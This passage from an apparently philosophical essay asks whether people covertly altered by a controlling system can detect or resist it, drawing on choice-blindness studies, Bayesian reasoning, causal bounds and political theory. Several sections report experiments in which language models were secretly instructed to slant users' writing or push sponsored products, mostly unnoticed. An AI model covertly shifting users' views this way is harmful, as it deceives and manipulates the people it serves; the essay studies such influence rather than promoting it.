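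Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had kept quiet because they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Pupils tend to widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened when they saw a swapped picture, whether or not they said anything.

The evidence is weaker for faces, which Johansson and colleagues had used. When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of faces, participants could later identify only 29 per cent of the swaps they hadn't reported. The researchers' headline figure of 65.5 per cent combines the two experiments, but 115 of the 135 swaps behind it come from the colour photographs. Some of the identifications may also be lucky guesses or inferences that people made once they knew about the trick.

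According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson answered the charge of mere politeness by saying that interviews after the 2005 experiment had confirmed that the effect was real and that people weren't just afraid to speak up. A live card trick also differs from a computer display, because people know that computers go wrong but don't expect a photograph to turn into another one in someone's hand. Some of the silent participants in the original experiment had probably noticed and some hadn't, and nobody can now say how many.

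The dispute bears on the argument about rebellion because a person's silence is poor evidence that she hasn't noticed anything, just as it is poor evidence that she consents. The participants who blamed their own typing detected the mismatch but misjudged its cause, as Marta does when she attributes her lost ambition to cold feet.

People also seem to notice more when they care. Grassi and colleagues cite studies in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 per cent of swaps, and adults answering questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, caught almost all of them. Detection also puts people on guard. In the colour-photograph experiment, participants became more likely to object as the swaps went on. Someone who has caught a controlling system's mistake once might be harder to fool a second time.

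### False answers that become real attitudes

Choice blindness comes closer to covert alteration if the false answer changes what the person later thinks. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues altered some of the answers that 140 people gave to political questions. Participants corrected only half of the alterations. When asked again a week later, they gave answers that had moved towards the false ones. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for the position they wrongly thought they held. A second experiment with 232 people found the same pattern.

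This suggests a simpler method for a controlling system than rewriting all of Marta's beliefs about Norway. The system could make her think she had already decided to stay, then ask her why. She would supply the reasons herself, so they would fit the rest of her mind better than anything the system could insert.

The method depends on her accepting the false record, and half of the alterations in the experiment failed at that point. Grassi and colleagues also suggest that some lasting shifts come from people who weren't sure of their first answer, saw the other one and changed their minds. Such a person may have noticed the change, although the experimenter had still deceived her about her first answer. A week is also short compared with the years Marta spent on her plan.

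### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Choice-blindness experiments give people false information about what they think, but experiments on AI writing assistants do not. The assistant suggests how a sentence might continue, and the writer is free to ignore the suggestion.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people in the United States wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, a language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared, which she could accept word by word.

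People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side in their posts. In a later survey, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The average opinion moved by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small shift.

Most writers saw nothing wrong with the suggestions. Only 10 per cent noticed that the assistant was one-sided when it agreed with them, compared with 30 per cent when it disagreed. About a third of those whose assistant shared their view thought it had affected their argument, as did about a fifth of the others.

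These figures are rough. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, warn against measuring covertness by asking people whether they know what a system is doing. People can be mistaken about how it works, and some tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Participants in the writing experiment were asked whether they agreed that the suggestions "were reasonable and balanced" and that the assistant "inspired or changed" their thinking. Someone who agreed with both statements out of habit would have counted as unaware of the bias but aware of the influence.

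Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because they worried that people asked earlier would stick to their answers. The assistant affected these recalled opinions too, by about 14 per cent of a standard deviation. Some people may have been trying to appear consistent. But if they misremembered, a small change in opinion also changed their memory of the earlier opinion, without the assistant acting on that memory directly.

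### Later experiments with the assistants

In a 2026 study, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues avoided relying on people's memories of their earlier opinions. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that they ran two experiments with 2,582 people. In the second, they recorded participants' opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before anyone wrote about them. People who then wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, unlike people who wrote alone.

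In the first experiment, on standardised tests in schools, writers' views shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30 per cent of writers who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and the list had less effect than the suggestions did, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* adds that about three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

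People may miss a writing assistant's influence because they still choose which words to keep. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people straight after they had written with an opinionated assistant, and played back a recording of each session as they talked. The writers described stopping to think, seeing a suggestion, and checking whether they agreed with it. They often kept it if they agreed, or if it merely didn't contradict them. They felt in control because they could always delete the text.

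They used a version of Evans's procedure, asking whether each suggestion was true, and often it was. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another because they "weren't wrong". Fake news and harassment are real problems, so each suggestion passed. He couldn't learn from this check that he would otherwise have written about something else. Another participant could see afterwards that he had drifted from his neutral starting point, and didn't mind. But one writer noticed during the task that the suggestions were oddly positive and suspected an agenda.

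Bhat and colleagues deliberately chose a strongly biased assistant to make its influence easier to observe. The teams behind the three studies share several members, and Bhat and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, so although the results agree, they aren't independent confirmations.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations (2026)* found a similar lack of awareness among shoppers. It reports two studies with 2,012 people and five leading language models. When a chatbot tried to persuade shoppers to buy sponsored products, only 22.3 per cent of them reported any bias.

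### Whether a warning helps

Warning participants about the assistant's bias didn't help in the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, though a warning should help if people overlook a bias because they aren't looking for it. The team warned some participants before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, and Dolan reports that neither group shifted any less. Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, which would be easy to ignore. But Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had alerted people to the bias itself, which makes the failure harder to explain.

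Warnings work better against other kinds of AI persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots (2026)* reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and to hide that aim. Disclosing the aim reduced the chatbot's influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion (2026)* also found that warnings gave some protection. The more specific warning told people which answer the chatbot would push them towards. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot trying to correct people's mistakes about economics persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased.

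A warning about a chatbot may be easier to use than one about a writing assistant, because the chatbot's arguments are visibly someone else's. You can remember that the chatbot wants to persuade you and discount what it claims. A writing assistant's suggestion appears in the middle of your own sentence and becomes your own words once you accept it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work if they appeared beside the suggestions as people wrote. The shopping study gives some reason for doubt, because participants in one version received an explicit warning and saw a "Sponsored" label beside the promoted products throughout, and the researchers still judged such disclosures insufficient to make the persuasion apparent.

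Warnings can also reduce some kinds of unnoticed influence. Earlier work by Vicente and Matute found that people who classified simulated medical images with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced the bias people picked up. The AI's errors in that task were easy to see, so people who were on guard could spot them.

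Noticing a bias is also different from resisting it. When warnings failed, people who had heard about the bias were still swayed as much as everyone else, but some of them may have spotted every slanted suggestion. So these experiments are better evidence about resistance than about detection, which is the subject of step 1.

### From unnoticed to unnoticeable

The experiments show only that some people didn't notice a sign, which is much weaker than the claim in Step 1 that an altered person can't notice one. In every experiment that measured awareness, some participants noticed the manipulation from the same evidence everyone else had. A slanted suggestion isn't undetectable if 30 per cent of its opponents recognise the slant. Most of the other participants were answering survey questions for a small fee and had no reason to look for one.

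The changes were also small, and small changes are easier to miss. A shift of half a point about standardised testing does not show that a person could lose her life's ambition overnight without noticing. Marta's ambition is connected to a language, a career and a sister. Hardly anything matters to her more, and the chocolate and cheating studies suggest that people keep better track of what matters to them.

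A system might get around the difficulty by going slowly. Eight shifts of half a point would move someone from one end of a five-point scale to the other, and she might miss each of them. If her memory of her earlier opinion shifted too, as may have happened in the 2023 experiment, she would have nothing fixed to compare her current opinion with. But nobody has shown that the shifts add up like this. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, and they say they don't know whether the shifts last or grow with repeated exposure. Someone halfway along might also start to disagree with her old friends and wonder why.

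None of this refutes step 1 for the God Machine, because its inventors stipulate that it works unnoticed. The evidence from card tricks and autocomplete doesn't support that stipulation, but it does support the more modest claim that people who look inward and find nothing odd have learned little about whether someone has influenced them.

The 2023 experiment shows how little an altered person can notice from the inside. Out of every hundred people who wrote with the favourable assistant, about 45 said social media is good for society. Assuming the assistant pushed nobody the other way, about 35 of them would have said so anyway, and the other ten said it because of the assistant. All 45 can report their opinion correctly, but none can tell by introspection whether the assistant caused it. The researchers can't identify the ten either, and know such people exist only by comparison with 507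 others who wrote without an assistant.

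## What evidence from outside the mind can show

Step 2 of the argument is that an altered person has no evidence of the alteration beyond what she can find in her own mind. A fact is evidence that a system altered Marta, though not necessarily proof, if it is more probable given that the system altered her than given that it didn't. The larger the difference, the more the fact should raise her confidence that the system altered her.

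### Marta's diary

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is easiest to use with odds:

odds of alteration after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the system altered her, divided by its probability if the system didn't. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose Marta learns that a controlling system operates in her city and has changed the plans of about one in ten people like her. (The numbers are invented.) She starts with a probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, that it has changed hers. She first consults her feelings. Her wish to stay feels like her own, but it would feel that way whether or not the system had caused it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.10.

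Then she finds an old diary full of plans for Norway. If the system altered her, the chance of finding a diary that contradicts her present view is 0.8. If it didn't, the chance is 0.2, because people also drop plans for ordinary reasons. The ratio of these chances is 4, so the odds of alteration rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31.

A colleague who has never seen the diary remembers Marta talking eagerly about Bergen one Friday and shrugging when it came up the following Monday. People seldom lose interest in a plan that quickly without outside interference. If this memory also has a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds become 16 to 9 and the probability is 0.64.

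Marta can multiply the two ratios only because the colleague adds information that the diary doesn't contain. The diary shows that she changed her mind, and the colleague's memory shows that she did it over a weekend. Her sister could confirm that Marta once meant to come to Norway, but the diary has already established that, so her sister's word would hardly change the odds. Even if ten friends remembered the old plan, they would all be confirming the same fact, so their memories wouldn't count as ten independent pieces of evidence that Marta's mind was altered.

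The starting probability matters more than either piece of evidence. If the system is secret, Marta might reasonably put the chance that anyone is rewriting her desires at one in a million. The same diary and colleague would then raise it to about 16 in a million, and she'd be right to attribute the change to cold feet. A credible newspaper report that moved her from one in a million to one in ten would multiply the odds by more than 100,000. So step 2 is far more plausible when nobody knows the system exists, even if altered people have kept many old diaries.

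### When the system can edit the diary

Suppose the system can alter Marta's diary as well as her mind. If it leaves contradictions in altered people's diaries as often as they occur in everyone else's, the probability of a contradictory diary is 0.2 whether or not she has been altered. The likelihood ratio returns to 1, and without the colleague's evidence, the probability that she has been altered returns to 0.10.

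She also loses a source of reassurance if the system can edit the diary, because the diary's agreement with her present view is then no evidence that her mind is unaltered. If the system couldn't edit it, agreement would have a likelihood ratio of a quarter and would cut the probability of alteration to less than 3 per cent.

To leave no trace, though, the system must edit diaries so that they contradict their owners at the ordinary rate. If it removed every contradiction, every altered person's diary would agree with them, compared with 80 per cent of unaltered people's diaries. A consistent diary would then be weak evidence of alteration, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, and a contradictory one would prove that its owner was unaltered.

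Marta may not know whether the system can edit diaries. If she thinks there is an even chance that it could have edited hers, the contradictory diary is weaker evidence, but its ratio of 2.5 still raises the probability to about 0.22.

### What a lottery can reveal

People can find out much more about a system's influence by pooling what they know. For example, a lottery could connect 10,000 people to the system and keep another 10,000 out. A year later, 60 per cent of the connected people might say they want to stay in the country, compared with 50 per cent of the others.

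The standard error of that gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is the square root of (0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10,000) + (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10,000), or 0.7 percentage points. The gap is ten points, about 14 standard errors, and chance almost never produces a gap that large. The system therefore influences what people want, and establishing this didn't require anyone to notice anything about her own mind.

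It is much harder to say which of the 6,000 connected people who want to stay owe their wish to the system. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the quantity we need, which they call the probability of necessity. It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both in fact occurred. When a lottery decides who is exposed to the cause, this probability is at least

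1 − (rate among people kept out ÷ rate among people connected)

Here that is 1 − 50/60, or one in six. The same theorem gives an upper limit of five in six. Both limits are as tight as the figures allow, so a larger lottery with the same percentages wouldn't bring them closer together.

Two imaginary populations show why the range is so wide. In the first, the system makes 1,000 people want to stay who otherwise would not, and affects nobody else, so 1,000 of the 6,000 people who want to stay owe their wish to the system. In the second, it gives the wish to all 5,000 people who would have lacked it and removes it from 4,000 of the 5,000 who would have had it. Again 6,000 people want to stay, but 5,000 of them owe their wish to the system. The lottery would produce the same percentages in both populations.

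One in six is the exact answer only if the system never pushes anyone the other way, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. The estimate of how many people the 2023 writing assistant had swayed needed the same assumption. It is reasonable for an assistant that argues for one side, although some people react against a pushy argument, but less so for a system that treats each person differently. In the second population, the system also caused the attitude of the 4,000 connected people who don't want to stay, so it may have influenced you even if you hold the unpopular view.

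The lower limit depends on the ratio between the two rates. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubled risk as their test of legal responsibility, because the probability of necessity must then exceed one half. If half the population would want to stay anyway, the rate can't more than double, so this comparison could never raise the lower limit above one half, even if the system converted everybody. Influence is easier to trace when the opinion is rare. If the system raised support for some fringe belief from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, the probability that a connected believer held it because of the system would be at least two thirds, even though support rose by only two points.

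### From the group back to Marta

Researchers can narrow the range if they have also measured people's other characteristics, and *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives the tighter limits. Suppose that before the lottery, researchers recorded who was already planning to leave the country, and found that half of each group had such plans.

| | Want to stay, kept out | Want to stay, connected | Probability that a connected person who wants to stay owes this to the system |
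|---|---|---|---|
| Had no plan to leave | 90% | 95% | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Had a plan to leave | 10% | 25% | 0.60 to 1 |
| Everyone, without the breakdown | 50% | 60% | 0.17 to 0.83 |

The overall percentages haven't changed, but Marta can now learn more about her own case. She had planned to leave and now wants to stay, so the probability that the system caused this change is at least 0.60. For a neighbour who never thought of leaving, the probability that the system caused the wish to stay is low. Adding up the two rows also lowers the upper limit for the whole group from 0.83 to 0.29. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of how the system works can tighten the limits too.

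Marta can't also apply the diary's ratio of 4, because she already used the diary to determine which row she belongs to. She can still use the colleague's memory of the sudden change, which has a ratio of 4 and raises her minimum from 0.60 to about 0.86.

The comparison needs the lottery because, if people chose for themselves whether to connect, those who connected might have been keener to stay from the start, and that difference could explain the gap. The 2012 God Machine raises the same problem, because people who choose to disconnect from it probably differ in many ways from those who don't bother. If a machine covered every human being, only earlier generations would be left for comparison.

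Somebody must also collect and analyse the answers. If the system can alter the statisticians' minds or control what data they receive, its subjects can't rely on the result. The group knows more than Marta does only if the system can't reach some of its members.

### When her own judgement is in doubt

A system that changed Marta's wish to stay might also have changed how convincing she finds a diary, and so far she has assumed that her judgment of the evidence is sound. Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence that a person's own thinking is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* lists drugs and oxygen deprivation as sources of it, along with ordinary bias and fatigue.

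*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) describes a volunteer in a drug trial. The drug ruins the logical reasoning of 80 per cent of those who take it, though they feel normal. The volunteer has seen videos of earlier subjects confidently defending absurd answers. After drinking a cup of coffee, he solves an easy puzzle and is sure of his answer. The experimenters then tell him that the drug was in the coffee.

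Christensen thinks that the volunteer should become much less confident, even if he is one of the 20 per cent who are immune and his reasoning was flawless. He would be rash to bet heavily on his answer. If the question had concerned the dose for a critically ill patient, he would have a duty to ask someone else to check it. He also may not argue that he must be immune because his answer is obviously right, since the people in the videos argued in the same way.

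The case is odd because the facts of the puzzle still prove his answer, and he has learned nothing new about bulls. Christensen concludes that he must "bracket" his reasons, setting them aside at least in part even though they are good, because he can't trust himself to judge them. The drawback is that he ends up doubting something his evidence establishes.

Not everyone accepts this. Christensen reports that some people think the volunteer should be no more than 20 per cent confident, others that he should remain fully confident, and others something in between. Those who would let him keep his confidence can point out that logic supports his conclusion. But he can't tell from the inside whether it does, and the same advice would let every impaired subject keep his confidence.

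Marta's case is a little different because a desire isn't true or false. She should doubt the beliefs that support her wish to stay, such as her belief about rents in Bergen and her judgement that staying is best for her. Suppose people like her are right about rents 95 per cent of the time when nobody has interfered with them, and half the time when somebody has. If the probability of interference is 0.64, her confidence in her belief about rents should fall to about 0.66. That is still a belief, but a weak one on which to base the next ten years, and she could look up the rents.

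Suspending judgement is usually the cautious response to such doubts, but as long as Marta hasn't decided whether to emigrate, she stays in her home country, which is the outcome the system was built to produce.

### "How lucky that I wasn't primed"

Most of our beliefs have causes unrelated to their truth. The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried that he accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language only because he had studied at Oxford, since people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. If every such influence undermined a belief, hardly any beliefs would survive, so philosophers have tried to say which influences should worry us.

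*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) starts with a hypothetical experiment. You watch a short film, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then email you to say that half the participants saw hidden images that primed them to find the data convincing, but they won't say which half. You can't dismiss the possibility that you were primed by reasoning that pet therapy plainly works and so you must have been lucky. It's conceivable that the experimenter was primed too, but she can dismiss that possibility because she has no evidence for it.

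Vavova's example explains why Marta's doubt is more than idle speculation. Anyone might have been secretly altered, just as anyone might be a brain in a vat, but Marta's diary, a colleague's memory and the results of a lottery make alteration probable in her case. Vavova defends the principle that a person must revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. So Marta can't cite the high rents in Bergen as proof that nobody tampered with her opinion of the city.

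White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is more sceptical about such worries. As Vavova describes White's view, Cohen is really troubled by disagreement, because clever people who know the same arguments reject his conclusion. But an efficient controlling system could remove the disagreement. Vavova points out that the absence of dissenters would not be reassuring if a dictator had brainwashed everybody. A person who discovered the brainwashing would have reason to doubt her beliefs even if no one disagreed with her.

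In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) argues that whether someone should lose confidence on learning of an influence depends on how it worked. He compares two versions of Cohen's story. In the first, Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards of reasoning, but students misapply them by deferring to their professors. A student who learns this should become less confident, like a pilot who realises that she has been flying high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her judgement without her noticing. In the second, the universities teach different standards, and students apply them perfectly. Elga thinks that a student who learns this has no special reason for doubt, because nothing suggests that he has misapplied his own standards.

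This distinction closely matches the one between altering an attitude and altering the judge. If the system made Marta careless about evidence for staying, she has reason to distrust her conclusion. If it gave her new standards by which that evidence is convincing, then on Elga's view she can keep her conclusion and count herself lucky. The more thorough alteration therefore gets the more favourable verdict, as it does on Frankfurt's account of freedom.

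Elga argues for accepting this by imagining Jill, whose parents tossed a coin when she was a baby and gave her an injection that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive. They later show her the film of the coin toss and the injection. The injection also affects whatever she concludes after taking the film into account. If nobody could reasonably stand by a judgement while believing that a coin toss had shaped it, then no reasonable person could ever learn that this had happened to her. Elga finds that absurd, since Jill can plainly learn it.

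The argument shows that Jill may sometimes keep an opinion whose origin she knows to be arbitrary, but not that she should be as confident as before. Elga also allows that her opinion may change if the treatment put her at risk of breaking her own standards. Marta's situation is worse than Jill's in one way. A coin toss has no purpose, but whoever runs a controlling system chose Marta's new standards for one. If they would have chosen the same standards whether or not staying was good for her, then the fact that staying meets those standards is poor evidence that it is good for her.

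An influence can also improve someone's judgement. Vavova suggests that Cohen could have relaxed if he had learned, for example, that Harvard's leading philosopher was dangerously charismatic and Oxford's was dull. If a system had secretly made Marta less prone to panic or wishful thinking, learning this might rightly make her more confident. So after discovering that she was altered, she still needs some idea of how the alteration affected her accuracy before she can know what to believe.

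### When there is nothing left to reason with

Elga assumes, for simplicity, that lack of oxygen doesn't affect the pilot's reasoning about how to respond to the news that she may lack oxygen. Without that assumption, she might notice her altitude but, because she lacks oxygen, wrongly conclude that she is fine. A controlling system could target this kind of reasoning, and Marta might then look at a contradictory diary and find it unremarkable.

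Suppose she comes to distrust all her faculties. She doubts her memory, so she checks her diary, but she also doubts her reading of it. She calculates a 0.64 probability that her mind has been altered, then doubts the calculation. If she sets aside everything the system might have touched, she must also set aside her reasons for thinking there is a system, and those reasons were the basis for her suspicion.

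Christensen discusses an extreme version of this predicament, in which a person has evidence that whatever she concludes on some matter will be wrong. In one example, a navigator learns that he always picks the wrong turning in difficult places, even when he tries to compensate by going against his first inclination. He can still suspend judgement, but if he also learns that the right way is left whenever he does so, he cannot hold any stable opinion. A system that read Marta's thoughts and adjusted to each correction could put her in a similar position, where her friends could still work out the answer and only she could not.

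Vavova distinguishes local from global doubt. She rejects a stricter principle that a person must give up a belief unless she has independent reason to think she is not mistaken. White was suspicious of that demand because it leads to general scepticism, since nobody has independent proof that all her faculties work. Under Vavova's own principle, a person must revise a belief when she has independent evidence of error. She has to take something for granted to assess such evidence, so the principle doesn't apply if she sets everything aside.

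Vavova's principle requires Marta to lower her confidence if the system may have altered one of her beliefs, but not if it may have altered all of them. A controller therefore seems to gain an advantage by altering more. Vavova claims only that a rule for weighing evidence can't help someone who has no trusted beliefs to weigh it with, not that such a person has nothing to worry about. That seems right, but it means that a person could lose her reasons for suspicion when the danger is greatest.

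Elga's treatment of perception suggests how Marta might avoid this. Suppose you learn that while you slept, someone tossed a coin to decide whether to put your brain in a vat and feed it the experiences you would have had anyway. Elga thinks you should be seriously uncertain which way the coin landed. You can treat what you see as a reading that may be wrong, as drivers do with a mirror that makes cars look further away than they are. Marta can treat many of her reactions the same way. For example, she can check her sense that the diary is unremarkable, perhaps by asking whether a stranger finds it unremarkable too.

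She can do this only while she still trusts some of her faculties. She might use arithmetic to check her impression of the odds, and dated receipts to check her memory. Each of these checks can be questioned, but she doesn't have to question them all at once, and she has no reason to without evidence that the system affected them all.

### What makes a channel of evidence clean

The victim in the vat can't consult any outside evidence, because everything she sees, including any diary or friend, comes through the machine. A system with that much reach would make step 2 true, but it would also turn the argument about covert alteration into a version of a much older argument that nobody can know anything about the external world. Systems with less reach leave some outside evidence unaltered. The God Machine acts on modified neurons and doesn't change ink on paper. A writing assistant influences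 people who write with it, but it can't alter the letters they posted last year.

A channel of evidence is clean, for a person who wonders whether a system altered her, if it meets these conditions:

1. The system could not have changed the record, or controlled which records reached her.
2. The record is more probable if the system altered her than if it didn't, or less probable.
3. She can still read it correctly, or someone she can rely on can do so for her.
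4. If she combines it with other records, it adds something that they don't already show.

For example, thin air impairs a pilot's judgement but not her altimeter, which would show a lower altitude if she were not in danger. She must still be able to read the dial and remember what the number means.

Marta's diary may fail the first condition even if the system can act only on minds. A system that can change people's intentions could make Marta burn the diary, or make her husband rewrite it. But then it has altered a second person or caused another odd event, and each of these may leave evidence. Selecting which records Marta sees is harder to spot, because every record can be genuine. For example, the system could mislead her by letting through only the letters in which she complained about Norwegian winters.

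The more records there are of her plan, the more likely it is that one survives. Suppose that twenty separate records mention it, including a hospital's copy of her application and her language school's enrolment list, and that the system has a 95 per cent chance of finding and altering each one. The chance that at least one survives is about 64 per cent. If only one does, she still has to find it, and she might dismiss it as a mistake because the other nineteen contradict it. If she knows that the system could have reached those nineteen but not the one in Bergen, the Bergen record should count for more than the others.

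Another person can help with the third condition. Christensen emphasises that how higher-order evidence bears on a conclusion depends on whose thinking it concerns. The volunteer's friend also knows the coffee was drugged, but she hasn't drunk any, so she can trust her own solution to the puzzle. If Marta gives her diary and her colleague's account to her sister in Norway, who is beyond the system's reach, the sister can weigh them without bracketing anything. Marta then only has to judge whether her sister is honest and sensible, which is easier than using her own mind to check itself.

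She can't get the same help by comparing her present judgement with one she remembers making before the system could affect her, because the system may have altered that memory too. Christensen considers a drug that distorts people's memories of their earlier opinions as well as their reasoning. Someone who knows she may have taken it can't use those memories to reassure herself, however vivid they are, even if the drug never affected her. A written statement is better than a memory for this purpose if somebody outside the system's reach keeps it.

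Someone who knows that a system is coming can therefore prepare. Marta could have written a letter saying what she wanted and why, and what would count as a good reason for changing her mind, and left it with her sister. Reading it later, she could compare her present reasons with the ones she had said she would accept, and learn whether her old self would have been persuaded. She might no longer care what her old self thought, though.

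## Why an altered person may have no wish to resist

Suppose Marta reads the letter she left with her sister and concludes that the system probably changed her mind, but she likes her life and sees nothing to be upset about. According to step 4 of the argument, she has a motive to resist only if she both suspects the change and objects to it. Marta suspects it but doesn't object, and finding more evidence, such as another diary, won't make her object.

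### Probability, loss and cost

A simple rule shows how suspicion and objection work together. Marta has a motive to resist if

probability that the system altered her × loss if it did > cost of resisting

All three quantities are her own estimates. The loss is how bad she thinks it would be to leave an alteration in place, in arbitrary units, and the cost is what she thinks she would have to give up or risk to resist it. The rule assumes that resisting would work. Whether it would is a separate question about the means she has.

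Suppose a person thinks there is a 0.1 probability that a system altered her. She puts the loss from being altered at 100 and the burden of resisting, such as making a formal complaint, at 5. Her expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is more than 5, so she complains. If the system then lowers the loss she feels to 40, her expected loss drops to 4 and she keeps quiet, although she still thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it altered her.

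She therefore doesn't need to know that the system altered her to have a motive to complain, since a one-in-ten chance was enough while she minded. Knowing wouldn't be enough either, because if she were certain of the alteration but put the loss at 4, she still wouldn't spend 5 on a complaint.

At a probability of 0.1, the system can keep her from complaining by bringing the loss below 50, without making her indifferent. The more evidence she finds, the further it must reduce the loss. The diary raised the probability to 0.31, and at that level she complains unless the loss is below about 16. With the colleague's memory as well, the limit is about 8. A system that weakens her objection can therefore leak some evidence without prompting a complaint, but it can't leak much unless it removes almost all of the loss.

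A covert system could also make Marta timid, so that resistance seemed worse to her. If she came to dread making a fuss, and the burden of complaining rose to 11, she would keep quiet even with the loss back at 100. Ordinary tyrannies also make resistance seem worse, but they do it with threats, which people notice.

The rule is crude, since people sometimes resist on principle without considering whether it is worth it. They also resist for other people's sake. Marta might not care what the system did to her but still be furious that it did the same to a friend, and the loss should include that fury. To keep her quiet, the system would therefore have to change how she feels about alterations to other people's minds as well as her own.

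### Wants that shrink to fit

A loss can come to bother people less even when no one has interfered with them. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* uses the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that change unintentionally because a person can't have what she wanted. Elster contrasts this with deliberate character planning, as when someone who will never be rich tries to care less about money.

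A controlling system that everyone knows about could benefit from adaptive preferences without altering anyone's mind. If citizens can't switch it off, some may decide that the freedom it took was never worth having. Their sense of loss shrinks and they stop complaining, even though the system has never used its control over them. A search of their minds for signs of tampering would correctly find none.

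One way to recognise an adaptive preference is to restore the missing option and see whether the person wants it again. If Marta had lost interest in Norway because the border was closed, opening it might revive her interest. But the border was never closed. The system replaced her wish directly, so there is no missing option to restore that would bring it back.

Lukes (2005) is more interested in cases where somebody benefits from what other people want. Political scientists had mostly looked for power in open disputes, where they could see who won, or in the ability to keep a dispute off the agenda. In *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes adds a third kind of power, which is shaping what another person wants so that she never has a grievance to raise.

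It is hard to show that people would otherwise have wanted something else. Lukes draws on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against it in 1949, but Gary, where a single steel company dominated the economy, didn't do so until 1962. People in Gary probably didn't like dirty air any more than their neighbours did, but the comparison doesn't show what they felt. They may have stopped minding the smoke, or they may have minded it but feared for their jobs.

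Elster doubts that rulers can often make people want what suits the rulers. When the poor resign themselves to being poor, their rulers benefit, but it doesn't follow that the rulers caused the resignation. The controlling systems that philosophers imagine have the power that Elster doubts real rulers have. Lukes's third kind of power may therefore describe covert alteration better than it describes most governments.

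### Quiet people who object

The political scientist James Scott thought that people who look compliant have seldom been won over. In the late 1970s he lived in a Malaysian village where combine harvesters had taken much of the poor villagers' work. *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) reports that the poor rarely protested openly, but they mocked and cursed the rich in private, worked slowly, stole rice and occasionally damaged the machines. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) Scott found the same pattern among slaves, serfs and members of low castes, who said one thing to their masters and another among themselves.

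According to the rule, these people felt the loss as keenly as ever but had much to lose if they resisted openly. Anyone who took their silence for contentment, or concluded that power had reshaped their wants, would have been wrong.

Scott's evidence depends on people having somewhere to talk out of their masters' hearing. He allows that domination might reach people's private beliefs if rulers isolated them completely and watched them all the time. A system that reads thoughts watches more closely than any landlord could, and if it can also change thoughts, it could remove private resentment. Scott gives good reason to doubt that quiet villagers accept their domination, but his evidence doesn't show whether people under such a system would still object in private.

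A researcher can test whether quiet people are hiding objections or have none by changing one condition at a time. Making it safe to speak should bring out objections from people who are afraid, and good evidence of the alteration should prompt them from people who suspect nothing. If neither makes any difference, they probably don't mind, though the researcher still has to find out why.

Survey researchers use a method called a list experiment to measure how many people hold a sensitive opinion without anyone having to admit to it. Half the participants see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half do the same with those four statements and a sensitive fifth. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30 per cent of people agree with the sensitive one.

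Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, used this method with university students in Beijing. The sensitive statement was that the student completely trusted China's central government. Rejecting it is a weak form of dissent, since someone can trust a government a good deal without trusting it completely. The list implied that 69.7 per cent of students did not completely trust the government. When the researchers put the statement directly to other students, 68.9 per cent rejected it, so on this question, at least, hardly anyone seems to have been hiding distrust from them.

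A list experiment can hide a person's answer from other people, but not from a system that reads minds. If the system has already removed her objection, she has no secret answer to give and will respond just like someone who never objected. To detect the change, the researcher would have to know what she thought before, or compare her with people the system couldn't reach.

### Minding in advance

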